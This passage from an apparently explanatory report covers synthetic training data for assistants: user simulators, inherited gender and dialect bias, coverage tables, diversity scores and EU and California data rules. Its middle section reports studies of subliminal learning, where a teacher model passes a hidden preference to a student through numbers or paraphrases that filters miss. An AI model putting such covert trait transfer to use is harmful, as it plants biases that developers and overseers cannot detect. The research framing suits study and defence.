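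*Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song et al., 2025) lists four kinds of behaviour that existing simulators lack: asking for unavailable services, digressing, getting impatient and sending incomplete messages. Leading agents did significantly worse when simulated users behaved in these ways. This shows a weakness in the agents, but not that their training data caused it.

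Simulators can also affect training without producing a fixed dataset. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes their use in reinforcement learning, where the simulator determines which situations an assistant is trained on.

### Agents trained with more realistic users

Two experiments from 2026 used real people to test whether more realistic simulators produce better assistants. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) trained copies of a small assistant with different simulators. One was a language model prompted to act as a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on real users' messages. Then 283 people worked on writing tasks with two assistants side by side and chose the better answer at each turn.

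People preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the original assistant 58.1% of the time. They preferred the one trained with the prompted simulator to the original only 50.6% of the time, so that training had no measurable benefit. In an automated test, adding personas and real opening messages made the prompted simulator more useful for training, but still less useful than the fine-tuned one. The two assistants did not differ significantly in maths or coding on that test, so the gains may not extend to tool calling, where there is often one correct call.

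Chopra, Ghate and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, tested a tool-calling agent with simulated customers. They had a program repeatedly revise the code that writes the customers' personas, keeping versions whose conversations resembled those of the people in Zhou and colleagues' study. The simulated customers' messages shrank from an average of 54.6 words to 11.4, close to the human average of 9.2. People who read the conversations judged these customers to be human 80.4% of the time, about as often as real ones. This method changes only the prompt, so prompting can make simulated users more like humans than it did in the search experiments, at least when there are human conversations to guide it.

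Chopra, Ghate and colleagues then fine-tuned one copy of an agent on conversations with the standard simulator and another on a mixture that included the new customers. The amount of data was the same. In 239 live chats with 36 people, the results were as follows:

| Result | Standard simulator | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| Unwanted actions | 18.6% | 10.2% |
| Tool calls per chat | 7.9 | 5.0 |
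| Turns per chat | 13.5 | 15.2 |

The agent trained on the mixture apparently talked more and acted less hastily. However, if each agent had about half of the chats, the difference in completed tasks is about eight chats, which could be due to chance. The interface also revealed each task's details to participants bit by bit and suggested what they might say next. This may have favoured the agent trained with customers who reveal details gradually.

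Other experiments tested the trained agents only with simulated users. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) built a simulator from human conversations and 13 realistic behaviours, such as changing requirements partway through. Agents trained with it averaged 29.5 points across nine other simulators, versus 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user.

However, practice with difficult users does not always help. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hid some sentences in a simulated user's replies from the agent. When about 40% of sentences were hidden, an agent trained with full replies completed 41.2% of shop tasks, while one trained with the same gaps completed 39.2%. Prompting agents to ask more questions also made little difference to their success on separate booking tasks.

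A training method that gives credit for individual turns did better on those booking tasks. It raised a smaller agent's success rate from 72.0% to 76.8% when the gaps were present in both training and testing. The simulated users state every detail and do not know which ones the agent missed, so they resemble callers on a bad telephone line more than people who write in fragments.

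## Whether a generator's bias reaches the trained model

For a generator's bias to harm someone, four things have to happen:

- The generator favours some subjects, people or ways of talking.
- The dataset it produces has the same skew.
- A model trained on this dataset behaves differently because of the skew.
- The difference makes the model serve some people worse.

A generator's preferences may not skew the data, because a developer can correct them in the prompt. A model may also learn little from a skew in its data, and a change in its behaviour may not put any particular group at a disadvantage. Most experiments test only one or two of these connections.

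### Regional bias in generated news

An early study, *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator* (Yu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023), mainly tested how a prompt affects the dataset. ChatGPT wrote texts to train classifiers that sort news, product reviews and forum posts by topic. The simplest prompt for news was a template that asked for a New York Times article, with one blank for the topic. A program that recognises locations assigned 68.01% of these articles to North America and 0.69% to Africa. A second prompt, AttrPrompt, added a random continent, subtopic, length and writing style. In a sample that people checked, ChatGPT followed the requested location 96% of the time, so the new articles covered six continents fairly evenly.

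The figures for the simple prompt are approximate because many of its articles had no clear location and the program agreed with people on only 82% of a sample. Real New York Times articles also lean heavily toward North America, so much of the skew may reflect real news rather than generation bias. But the two differed on some topics, such as tennis, where real articles concerned North America much more often than Oceania and generated ones showed the opposite pattern.

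Classifiers trained on AttrPrompt's texts were more accurate on all four datasets:

| Training data | News | Product reviews | Reddit posts | StackExchange posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 75.5% | 57.3% | 53.5% | 42.9% |
| AttrPrompt | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.3% | 49.0% |
| Real texts | 83.8% | 82.2% | 84.2% | 67.6% |

These results show that varied prompts produce better training data, but they don't show that regional bias lowered accuracy. AttrPrompt changed several attributes at once, and only the news prompt specified a location. Training on real news gave the highest accuracy, even though that news was also skewed toward North America. The test articles came from the same newspaper, so a classifier that handled African news badly would have lost little accuracy.

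### Training on deliberately biased text

Researchers can test whether bias passes from a dataset to a model by putting a known bias into the data. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) prompted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write biographies with several kinds of gender bias. They then fine-tuned the same model on 3,600 biographies, 5% to 50% of them generated and the rest real.

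Training with generated biographies made the model better at identifying men's professions and worse at identifying women's than training on real biographies alone. This happened with every kind of bias and every proportion tested. The model's salary recommendations rose for both sexes, but usually more for men. In a hiring task, the widest disparities came from biographies generated with a neutral prompt, which gave no gender cues and did nothing to balance the sexes.

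In a parallel experiment on cultural bias, replacing 10% or 20% of the data with biased text generally improved performance on tasks with little connection to the bias, such as detecting hate speech, but lowered it on closely related tasks, such as detecting misogyny. The experiments show that a model can absorb a bias from its training data. They are weaker evidence of how much bias an ordinary generator would add, because most of the prompts were requests for biased text.

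### Gender gaps over five rounds of synthetic data

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, on 27,752 human-written biographies, about 991 for each of 28 professions. They then had the model write the next training set, without asking for any bias, and repeated this for five rounds.

The model generated the biographies in two ways. In seeded generation, it was given the first 30 tokens of a human biography and continued it, so about half of the average text was synthetic. In few-shot generation, it was given three human biographies and wrote a new one for a given profession.

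They also trained on the results in two ways. In recursive training, the same model kept learning from its own output. In iterative training, a fresh copy of an earlier model learned from each new dataset, so changes could pass between rounds only through the text. For comparison, they trained a model repeatedly on the human biographies.

After each round, the model read about 19,600 human biographies and chose between the correct profession and a similar one, such as nurse and physician. Proskurina and colleagues calculated the gender gap as follows:

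gap = √(average over professions of (accuracy for men − accuracy for women)²)

The table gives the gap in percentage points. Round 0 is the first training on human biographies, which all the versions share.

| Round | Human only | Recursive, seeded | Recursive, few-shot | Iterative, seeded | Iterative, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
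| 2 | 11.3 | 15.4 | 18.8 | 17.4 | 16.4 |
| 3 | 12.4 | 15.9 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 18.2 |
| 4 | 12.6 | 20.4 | 13.9 | 18.3 | 19.7 |
| 5 | | 19.4 | 13.5 | 17.9 | 18.9 |

The gap was wider after every round of training on synthetic text than after the first training on human text, while further training on human text narrowed it slightly. This is good evidence that the synthetic text contributed to the wider gap, and not just the extra training. Much of the increase came in the first synthetic round, and the gap then rose and fell by several points in later rounds.

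A few professions with large differences also strongly affect the result, because the formula squares each difference. Attorneys, pastors and nurses account for more than half of the final figure for recursive seeded training. In that version, the trained model at first recognised female nurses 9 percentage points more often than male nurses, and 43 points more often after five rounds. Other differences were unstable. For example, the gap for people who work as models went from 21 points in women's favour in round 4 to 24 points in men's favour in round 5.

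In recursive few-shot training, the gap returned almost to its starting point, but the model's accuracy at identifying professions fell from 80% to 72%. Its score on the knowledge test MMLU fell from 42% to 25%, which is what guessing would give. A model whose answers often don't depend on the biography will give more similar results for men and women, so a narrower gap is not necessarily an improvement.

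Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias increases before the usual measures show any damage. The first round of recursive seeded training fits this, since the gap grew by 2.7 points while the MMLU score hardly changed. They also point out that perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for the model to predict, kept improving, but they measured it on each round's own training text, and a model's own output is easy for it to predict. Repeated training on human biographies also lowered the MMLU score, to 35%, so the synthetic text cannot be the only cause of the later decline.

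### Why balancing the professions was not enough

The human dataset had equal numbers of nurses and surgeons, but not equal numbers of men and women in each profession. Among the test biographies, which come from the same collection, about 91% of the nurses are women and 85% of the surgeons are men. If the training data had similar proportions, only about 90 of the 991 nurses were men.

Balancing the sexes within each profession would help, but probably would not remove the gap. The model already had a gap of 10.3 points before training on the biographies, because of associations from its earlier training. The results for seeded generation also suggest that the numbers of men and women do not fully explain the gap. The first 30 tokens of a biography usually reveal the person's gender through a name or pronoun, so the continuations should have kept roughly the same proportions of men and women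 as the human-written biographies. The gap still widened, probably because the generator gave men and women in the same profession different kinds of careers or described them differently.

### A shortcut that synthetic data barely strengthened

Synthetic data do not strengthen every bias. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (Zhang and Pavlick, 2025) examines a shortcut in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In MultiNLI, a human-written dataset, a second sentence that uses only words from the first usually follows from it. But "The doctor called the nurse" does not follow from "The nurse called the doctor". The HANS test contains many such cases, so models that rely on shared words do badly on it.

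Zhang and Pavlick expected synthetic data to make classifiers more likely to use this shortcut. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on MultiNLI and had it generate 1.8 million new examples. They trained six classifiers on different amounts of real data, from none to about 392,000 examples. They then trained each classifier further on up to 73,080 synthetic examples or the same number of real ones.

The synthetic data did contain more word overlap:

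| Relation between the sentences | Full overlap, real | Full overlap, synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| The second follows from the first | 1.64% | 3.85% |
| Neither follows nor contradicts | 0.05% | 0.12% |
| The second contradicts the first | 0.13% | 0.24% |

Overlap became about twice as common for all three relations, so a model had more chances to learn it as a shortcut. Because the increase was similar across the relations, the shortcut became only slightly more reliable. Among examples with full overlap, the second sentence follows from the first in 89.9% of the real ones and 91.7% of the synthetic ones.

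Zhang and Pavlick predicted that training on synthetic data would raise the classifiers' scores on MultiNLI and lower them on HANS, but this clearly happened only for the classifier that started with 20,000 real examples. The classifier that started with all the real data also lost accuracy on HANS, though not consistently as the amount of synthetic data grew. In most settings, further training on real data raised HANS accuracy more, or lowered it less, than training on synthetic data did.

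They then selected synthetic examples in which the second sentence followed from the first if and only if all its words also appeared in the first. Training on these examples pushed accuracy toward zero on the HANS cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. A strong skew in the dataset therefore did reach the model, but the ordinary generator had not produced one, perhaps because its training on 390,000 human examples kept it close to their proportions. The study covers one shortcut and an old model, so other cues may behave differently. In the travel assistant's data, for example, the generator's style identified two intents almost perfectly, and F1 for those intents fell by more than half.

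### Preferences that pass through unrelated text

A trait can also pass from one model to another through text that seems unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told a model (the teacher) in its prompt that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model (the student) on the numbers. The student named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before fine-tuning.

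Rephrasing can have the same effect. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on other subjects, such as how microscopes work. A language model checked that each paraphrase kept the original meaning, and a keyword filter removed references to the animal. Gisler and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the paraphrases, and a comparison model on paraphrases written without the instruction.

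The student's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points relative to the comparison model, and its preference for eagles rose by 11.1. The increases for elephants and wolves were less than 3 points, and the increase for owls could be due to chance. When the teacher paraphrased insults about dolphins, the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. A filter that compares meanings, like those used for reworded requests, would therefore miss this kind of bias.

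The effect depends heavily on how developers train the student. In 2026, researchers reported several conditions:

- **Training method.** Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, but not when they trained all the weights. The best size for the added set varied from one animal to another.
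- **Prompt.** Nief and colleagues trained a student with its usual system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. With the same prompt in the test, it named wolves in up to 50% of its answers, compared with 9% before training. Without a system prompt, the figure was at most 13%.
- **Trait.** Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain the effect as a fixed shift in the teacher's internal activity, which the student learns to copy. Preferences for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not transfer, and applying the shift directly to the original model did not produce these preferences either.

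Blank and colleagues also found no transfer when they trained all the weights of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. However, in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found transfer when they trained all the weights of Pythia-160M, a far smaller model. Training all the weights may therefore prevent transfer in some models but not in others.

Tang and colleagues also tested whether teacher and student must start from the same model. Using different settings, they trained many students on a teacher's numbers and compared them with students that had learned from an unbiased model. The table shows how often a student's preference was stronger than every comparison student's, and the median increase in those cases.

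| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect can pass from one model to a different one, but it is then usually much weaker. A developer can reduce the risk by rewording requests with one model and fine-tuning an unrelated model on the results.

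The numbers may also have carried more information than they appeared to. Tang and colleagues made new sequences by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies as in the teacher's sequences. These still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. So at least part of the signal can be a skew in how often each number appears, which a program could detect by counting even though a reader would overlook it.

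Testing a student only for the teacher's own preference can also miss the effect. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often acquire a related trait, such as a preference for a different colour from the teacher's.

It is unclear how much subliminal learning matters for ordinary assistants. In the experiments, researchers used a prompt or extra training to give most of the teacher models a strong preference, and they tested the students on favourite animals. A rephrasing model's usual habits, such as politeness, are visible in its sentences, and a student can learn them without any hidden signal.

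### Harm to dialect speakers

There is little evidence that synthetic training data lead to worse service for identifiable groups. The tests on biographies come fairly close to showing this, because male nurses could miss out on jobs if a recruiting tool failed to recognise them. But in those tests a model sorted texts or made hypothetical recommendations, and no applicant was affected.

*Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that model-written text in this dialect contained stereotypes and was more positive in tone than text written by people. Rephrasing models also tend to normalise dialect and personal voice. A dataset generated or rephrased by such models would probably contain little of the dialect as people use it.

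*DialectLLM* (2026) cites studies in which models did worse at classification, question answering and reasoning for users who did not write in standard American English. It suggests that many of these errors begin when a model fails to identify the dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models, and all of them favoured standard American English even when the user wrote in African American English.

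These findings are consistent with a generator's bias reaching users, but they do not establish that synthetic data caused the problem, because human-written training text also contains far more standard English than dialect. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) found lower scores on questions in non-standard English, but its explanation is only that a shortage of dialect in the training data "could potentially" be responsible.

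A direct test would change only the wording of the training data, as Herzig and Berant did with database questions. Researchers could train one copy of an assistant on requests that a model had reworded and another on the same requests in the words of speakers of various dialects. Dialect speakers and speakers of standard English would then use both copies for the same tasks. If only the dialect speakers succeeded less often with the first copy, the rewording would be the likely cause.

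## Counting what a synthetic dataset covers

Experiments with real users are the most direct way to learn whether gaps in a dataset do harm, but developers can run them only late in a project. They can find many of the gaps earlier by counting what the dataset contains. To do this, they need to record how each example was produced and decide what to count, but they don't need any real requests.

### A record for every example

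A lineage record is a note on an example that lists the steps that produced it. The three-domain assistant might have this one for a health request:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Schema entry | log_dose(medicine, time) |
| Template | Health 7: "Log {medicine} at {time}" |
| Slot values | ibuprofen and 8 am, both from a fixed list |
| Seed sentence | "Log ibuprofen at 8 am" |
| Rephrasing model | Name, version, prompt and temperature |
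| Rewording | "ibuprofen 8am" |
| Filter | Rejected, because the parser produced a calendar event |

Rejected examples like this one are worth keeping because the finished dataset alone doesn't show why health requests are rare. The full records show that few of the seed sentences were about health and that the filter rejected an unusually large share of their rewordings.

Counting by template narrows down the cause. The rephrasing model wrote 100 rewordings for each of the 20 health templates, and an average of 60 per template survived. If every template lost about 40, the parser probably has trouble with medical words in general. If twelve templates lost none and eight lost all 100, the developer should look at what those eight have in common.

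Counting examples by the model that reworded them can reveal a shortcut that a classifier might learn. If one model reworded every health request and another reworded everything else, a classifier could recognise health requests by their style. This may have happened with the two synthetic intents in the travel assistant's data.

*Privasis* (Kim, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) keeps much of this information for about 1.4 million fictional personal records, such as medical notes, legal documents and text messages. Kim and colleagues generated the records to train models that remove private details from text. Before writing each record, a language model proposed a person's profile, a type of record, a background situation and a format, and the dataset keeps these choices as labels. The paper also reports which models wrote the records (67.9% came from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI)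 and how many records each filter removed.

One filter removed 66,894 records for having fewer than 64 words. It probably affected text messages and brief notes much more than legal documents. Checking this would require a count of removals for each type of record, because the total combines them.

### A table with empty cells

A coverage table counts the examples for each combination of several properties. For an assistant, useful properties include the domain, the interaction style and the variety of English. The domain comes from the lineage record. Style and variety should come from labelling the finished sentence, because a model may not follow its instructions. When Chataigner and colleagues asked GPT-4o for African American English, it sometimes didn't produce it.

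Here are invented counts for the assistant's 18,000 finished examples:

| Style and variety | Calendar | Media | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentence, standard American English | 10,920 | 5,140 | 1,160 |
| Full sentence, Indian English | 434 | 234 | 40 |
| Fragment, standard American English | 46 | 24 | 0 |
| Fragment, Indian English | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Correction in a second turn, standard American English | 0 | 0 | 0 |
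| Correction in a second turn, Indian English | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nine of the 18 cells are empty, for different reasons. The six cells for corrections cannot be filled because no template has a second turn.

The missing calendar fragments in Indian English may just be rare. About 3.8% of the full calendar sentences are in Indian English. At that rate, 46 calendar fragments would include 1.8 in Indian English on average, and none about one time in six. A larger dataset would probably contain some.

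Generating more data might not fix a shortage of health fragments such as "ibuprofen 8am". Suppose the lineage records show that the rephrasing model wrote 40 of them and the filter rejected them all. The developer then needs to fix the filter rather than the templates.

With many properties, most cells will be empty in any dataset. Ten properties with four values each make more than a million combinations. A more practical measure is the share of value pairs, such as "fragment" with "health", that occur together at least once. The same ten properties have only 720 such pairs.

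The assistant's table has 21 pairs: nine of a domain with a style, six of a domain with a variety, and six of a style with a variety. Fifteen occur, or 71%. Five of the missing pairs involve corrections and are impossible under the templates, and the sixth is health with fragments. Excluding the five impossible pairs raises the share to 15 of 16, or 94%. The 94% measures how well the generator used its templates, but the 71% is more relevant to users, who will make corrections whether or not the templates allow for them.

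The measure is lenient because a pair counts even if it occurs only once. Indian English fragments occur only twice, both times in media requests, and a model is unlikely to learn much from two examples. If a pair must occur at least 50 times, the share falls from 71% to 52%. There is no general rule for how many examples are enough, so the developer has to choose a threshold and report it.

The table also shows gaps only in the properties and values someone chose to include. The home assistant's schema doesn't include podcasts, so a table based on it would have no empty cell for them.

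### Generating questions to fill the gaps

A generator can use such a table as a plan. *CoverSynth* (Sharma, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) does this to write questions for testing systems that search a company's documents. The same approach could also guide how training data is generated.

Their table has 32 cells. It combines eight kinds of question, such as comparisons and questions about causes, with whether the answer needs several files and whether the system must find one fact before it can look for the next. They measure how evenly the questions fill the cells with a normalised entropy:

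evenness = −Σ p ln p / ln(number of cells)

Here p is the share of questions in a cell. The result is 1 if every cell has the same number of questions and 0 if one cell has them all. The assistant's coverage table scores 0.35.

The generator prioritizes documents that have few questions so far and avoids phrasings it has used too often. It also writes questions that the documents cannot answer, with a separate quota for each property of these questions. A dataset can meet all such quotas and still lack a particular combination of properties.

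The method needs no real questions. On five collections of documents, the new questions scored between 0.77 and 0.91 for evenness, compared with 0.35 to 0.70 for existing question sets. They filled 28 of the 32 cells for a collection of IBM support notes but only 19 for one of company policies. The policy documents are short, and only 11 of 100 answerable questions about them required finding one fact before another. Some cells may therefore be nearly impossible to fill from these documents with any generator.

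Filling more of the table can expose failures that an existing test misses. The human-written questions about the policies each had a single supporting passage, and for 91% of them every search system tested found all the right documents. This was true of only 12% of the generated questions, most of which needed several documents.

Wider coverage also left fewer questions for each topic. In a collection of legal documents, 150 generated questions covered every group of related topics, while an existing set of the same size missed 59% of the groups. But only 76% of the documents belonged to a group with at least five generated questions, compared with 99% for the existing set.

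Sharma and colleagues also checked whether the cited passages were sufficient and necessary for answering the questions, and whether other passages would do as well. Human-written questions matched or outperformed the generated ones in four of seven comparisons.

A dataset can cover its categories evenly without being realistic. The generated questions scored 0.98 or 0.99 for how evenly they covered different types of user, but a language model had inferred those types from the documents. The score shows that the questions fit the generator's plan, but it doesn't show whether the plan matches the people who will use the system.

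### Scores for variety

Diversity scores summarise a dataset in one number and usually need no table. The simplest is the compression ratio, which is a file's size divided by its size after compression with a program such as gzip. Compression replaces repeated strings with short references, so repetitive text shrinks more. A 1,000-kilobyte file that shrinks to 200 kilobytes has a ratio of 5, while a more varied file of the same size might shrink to 400 kilobytes, a ratio of 2.5. Since gzip only detects repeats within about 32 kilobytes of each other, developers should shuffle the examples before compressing them and compare files of similar size.

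The rate of repeated part-of-speech patterns is the share of examples that contain at least one grammatical pattern common in the dataset. A high rate means many sentences share constructions. The rate can reveal repetition that compression misses, because sentences with the same pattern may share few words. It depends on how long and how frequent a pattern must be to count, and also on the length of the requests, because short ones have less room for patterns.

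Cluster entropy measures the variety of subjects. A program turns each example into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and sorts similar embeddings into clusters. If pₖ is the share of examples in cluster k, the entropy is:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

The exponential of H is easier to interpret, as the number of equally large clusters that would have the same entropy. If each of the assistant's domains forms one cluster, H is 0.633 × 0.457 + 0.300 × 1.204 + 0.067 × 2.708, or about 0.83. Its exponential is 2.30, so the dataset is as varied as one with 2.30 equally common domains. The table compares this with other mixes:

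| Mix | Calendar | Media | Health | Effective domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 63.3% | 30% | 6.7% | 2.30 |
| Equal shares | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 3.00 |
| Real use | 40% | 20% | 40% | 2.87 |
| Media and health swapped | 40% | 40% | 20% | 2.87 |

Equal shares get the highest possible entropy score, but they differ from real use, with too many media requests and too few calendar and health requests. The last mix has the same score as real use but half as many health requests, because entropy does not depend on which domain has which share. A developer who only tried to raise the score would overshoot the real mix without noticing.

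In *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data*, Havrilla, Dai and colleagues (2024) use "diversity" informally for both the "self-similarity" and the "coverage" of data, which can obscure the difference between them. They conclude that diverse training data are essential if a model is to handle inputs unlike those it was trained on. A low diversity score is therefore a useful warning, but a high one does not show that the dataset contains what users need.

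Clusters treat two examples as either alike or different. The Vendi score allows for degrees of similarity. A program compares every pair of examples on a scale from 0 to 1, arranges the results in a square matrix and divides it by the number of examples. The score comes from the matrix's eigenvalues λᵢ, which describe how strongly the examples group together:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

If all the examples are identical, the score is 1. If no two have anything in common, the score equals the number of examples. Two sentences with a similarity of 0.8 give eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1 and a score of 1.38, so the second sentence adds 0.38 to the score, while a completely different one would add 1.

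Most programs that measure a dataset's coverage compare embeddings, which tend to be close together for sentences with the same meaning. By this measure, "Yellow submarine, kitchen" adds little to a dataset that already has the same request as a full sentence, although an assistant needs to understand both.

G-Vendi uses the same formula as the ordinary Vendi score but compares gradients instead of embeddings. An example's gradient describes how training on it would change a model's weights, so two examples count as similar if a model would learn much the same thing from both. A fragment may therefore add more to G-Vendi than to the ordinary Vendi score if the model does not yet handle fragments well. G-Vendi takes more computation, so it is usually run with a small model, and the result depends on which model is used. Like the other scores, it does not measure how often users make each request.

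### High scores and missing groups

The experiments with *Privasis* show how much these scores can disagree. Its generator revises each record up to three times. It accepts a revision based on a language model's judgment of quality and on how much the revision raises the Vendi score of a sample of finished records. Kim and colleagues removed parts of this procedure and generated 500 records with each version:

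| Version | Vendi score | Average similarity | Distinct word pairs | Word entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 57.3 | 0.322 | 0.890 | 7.14 |
| No revision | 53.2 | 0.324 | 0.885 | 7.07 |
| Revision without the Vendi score | 50.1 | 0.354 | 0.863 | 7.40 |
| No choice of record type and format | 39.4 | 0.408 | 0.905 | 7.48 |

Removing the choice of record type and format lowered the Vendi score by almost a third, even though the generator still used that score to select revisions. But the share of distinct word pairs rose slightly and the records used their vocabulary more evenly, so a developer who measured only words would have judged this version the most varied of the four. The smaller differences are less certain, because the same model scored 62.8 in a separate comparison of generators.

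*Privasis* also scores well against human writing. Its health records have an average similarity of 0.321, compared with 0.654 for MIMIC-III, a collection of real hospital notes. Part of that difference is probably because all of MIMIC-III's notes come from one hospital.

Kim and colleagues counted the ethnicity labels in the profiles and found that some groups were still under-represented compared with real-world demographics, particularly East Asian, Latin American, Hispanic and Mestizo people. The counts are approximate because language models wrote the labels and mixed regional categories, such as "European", with "Black", which refers to appearance. A fixed list of labels would have made the gaps easier to measure, and quotas based on it could have reduced them.

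### How often researchers measure diversity and fairness

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data*, introduce a framework called LLM Data Auditor and use it to check what researchers measure. They selected works to represent the main methods for each kind of data. The table shows how many of them measured diversity:

| Kind of data | Works | Measured | Partly measured |
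|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Reasoning | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Tables | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Images and video | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Agents | 6 | 1 | 0 |

Only two of these 34 works measured diversity explicitly. Of these kinds of data, the survey checks for fairness only in tables, where two of the seven works measured it. Zhang and colleagues warn that more diverse data can be less fair, for example if a generator adds people from a minority group but describes them less accurately than others.

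The survey presents the counts as a snapshot of selected works, not an estimate for the whole field. Some of these works, such as a method for correcting text against evidence, would have had little reason to measure diversity. The agent data come mostly from robots, driving simulations and models of physical systems, so the survey provides little evidence about tool-calling datasets.

### What the law requires

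Article 10 of the EU AI Act covers the data used to develop high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Providers must examine training, validation and test data for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must take steps to detect, prevent and reduce these biases, and identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance with the Act. The data must also be "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose. The article makes no exception for synthetic data. A coverage table could help a provider find gaps, but to show that the data are representative, the provider would also need to know something about the people concerned.

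These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July 2026, extended the deadlines. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the expected year for the Act to take full effect. The amendment also makes some checks easier by extending the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

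A calendar and music assistant would usually not count as high-risk. Its underlying language model may still fall under the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which have applied to new models since August 2025. Providers must publish a summary of the training content using a European Commission template. The template has a section where providers report whether they trained the model on AI-generated data, what kind of data it was and which models generated it, but it does not require counts by schema entry, prompt or filter.

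California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of publicly available generative AI systems to publish a summary of their training data. It also applies to developers who substantially change a system, for example by fine-tuning it. In the summary, developers must disclose whether they used synthetic data generation to develop the system. They may also explain why they needed synthetic data, but the law does not require them to report which users or requests the data leave out.

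## Comparing a synthetic dataset with real use

A coverage table can show that a dataset contains no corrections, but not how often users make them. To find out, a developer needs a reference sample, a set of real user requests to compare with the synthetic dataset. The requests might come from product logs, people trying out a prototype or public conversation datasets.

### Precision and recall

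Precision is the share of synthetic items that resemble real ones, and it falls when a generator writes requests that nobody would make. Recall is the share of real items that the synthetic data cover, so a schema that omits podcasts lowers it if users ask for them. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues, 2018) proposed measuring the two separately for image generators, because a single score cannot distinguish unrealistic pictures from a lack of variety.

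Both measures need a rule for when two items resemble each other, since people rarely word a request identically. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, base their rule on embeddings. For each human text, they measure the distance to its 15th-nearest human neighbour. The median of these distances, ε, is the cut-off, and two texts match if they are no further apart than ε. If H is the set of human texts and M the set of model texts:

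recall = share of texts in H with at least one text from M within ε

precision = share of texts in M with at least one text from H within ε

In their example, four people and a model suggest uses for a rope. The people answer "Lasso cattle", "Lasso cows and steer", "Create a swing" and "Wear it as a belt". The model answers "Lasso cattle", "Create a swing" and "Use it as a lash". Three of the four human answers are close to one of the model's, so recall is 75%. Two of the model's three answers are close to a human one, so precision is 67%.

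Yang and colleagues tested five open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, each at a low and a high temperature. The tasks were to list uses for a rope, list ten unrelated words, and write a short piece of Harry Potter fan fiction. As a baseline, they also compared the human texts with an equally large second set of human texts:

| Task | Precision, models | Precision, people | Recall, models | Recall, people |
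|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for a rope | 94.4% | 90.0% | 35.2% | 88.9% |
| Unrelated words | 97.7% | 93.0% | 38.6% | 89.4% |
| Fan fiction | 96.6% | 89.9% | 46.7% | 88.5% |

The models' texts fell within the human range more often than other people's texts did, but they covered at most about half as many human texts. For the rope, Qwen2.5-7B at low temperature had the highest precision of all the settings (99.6%) but the lowest recall (9.5%), so a developer who checked only whether the answers looked realistic would have chosen the setting that missed the most human texts.

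A higher temperature raised average recall for the rope from 21% to 50% and lowered precision from 97% to 92%. On the word lists, even the best setting achieved only 75% of the human level of recall overall, and 24% for the 30% of human texts least like the rest. Pooling all the settings gave ten times as many texts as the human baseline, but they still covered 11% to 22% fewer human texts than the baseline did, depending on the task.

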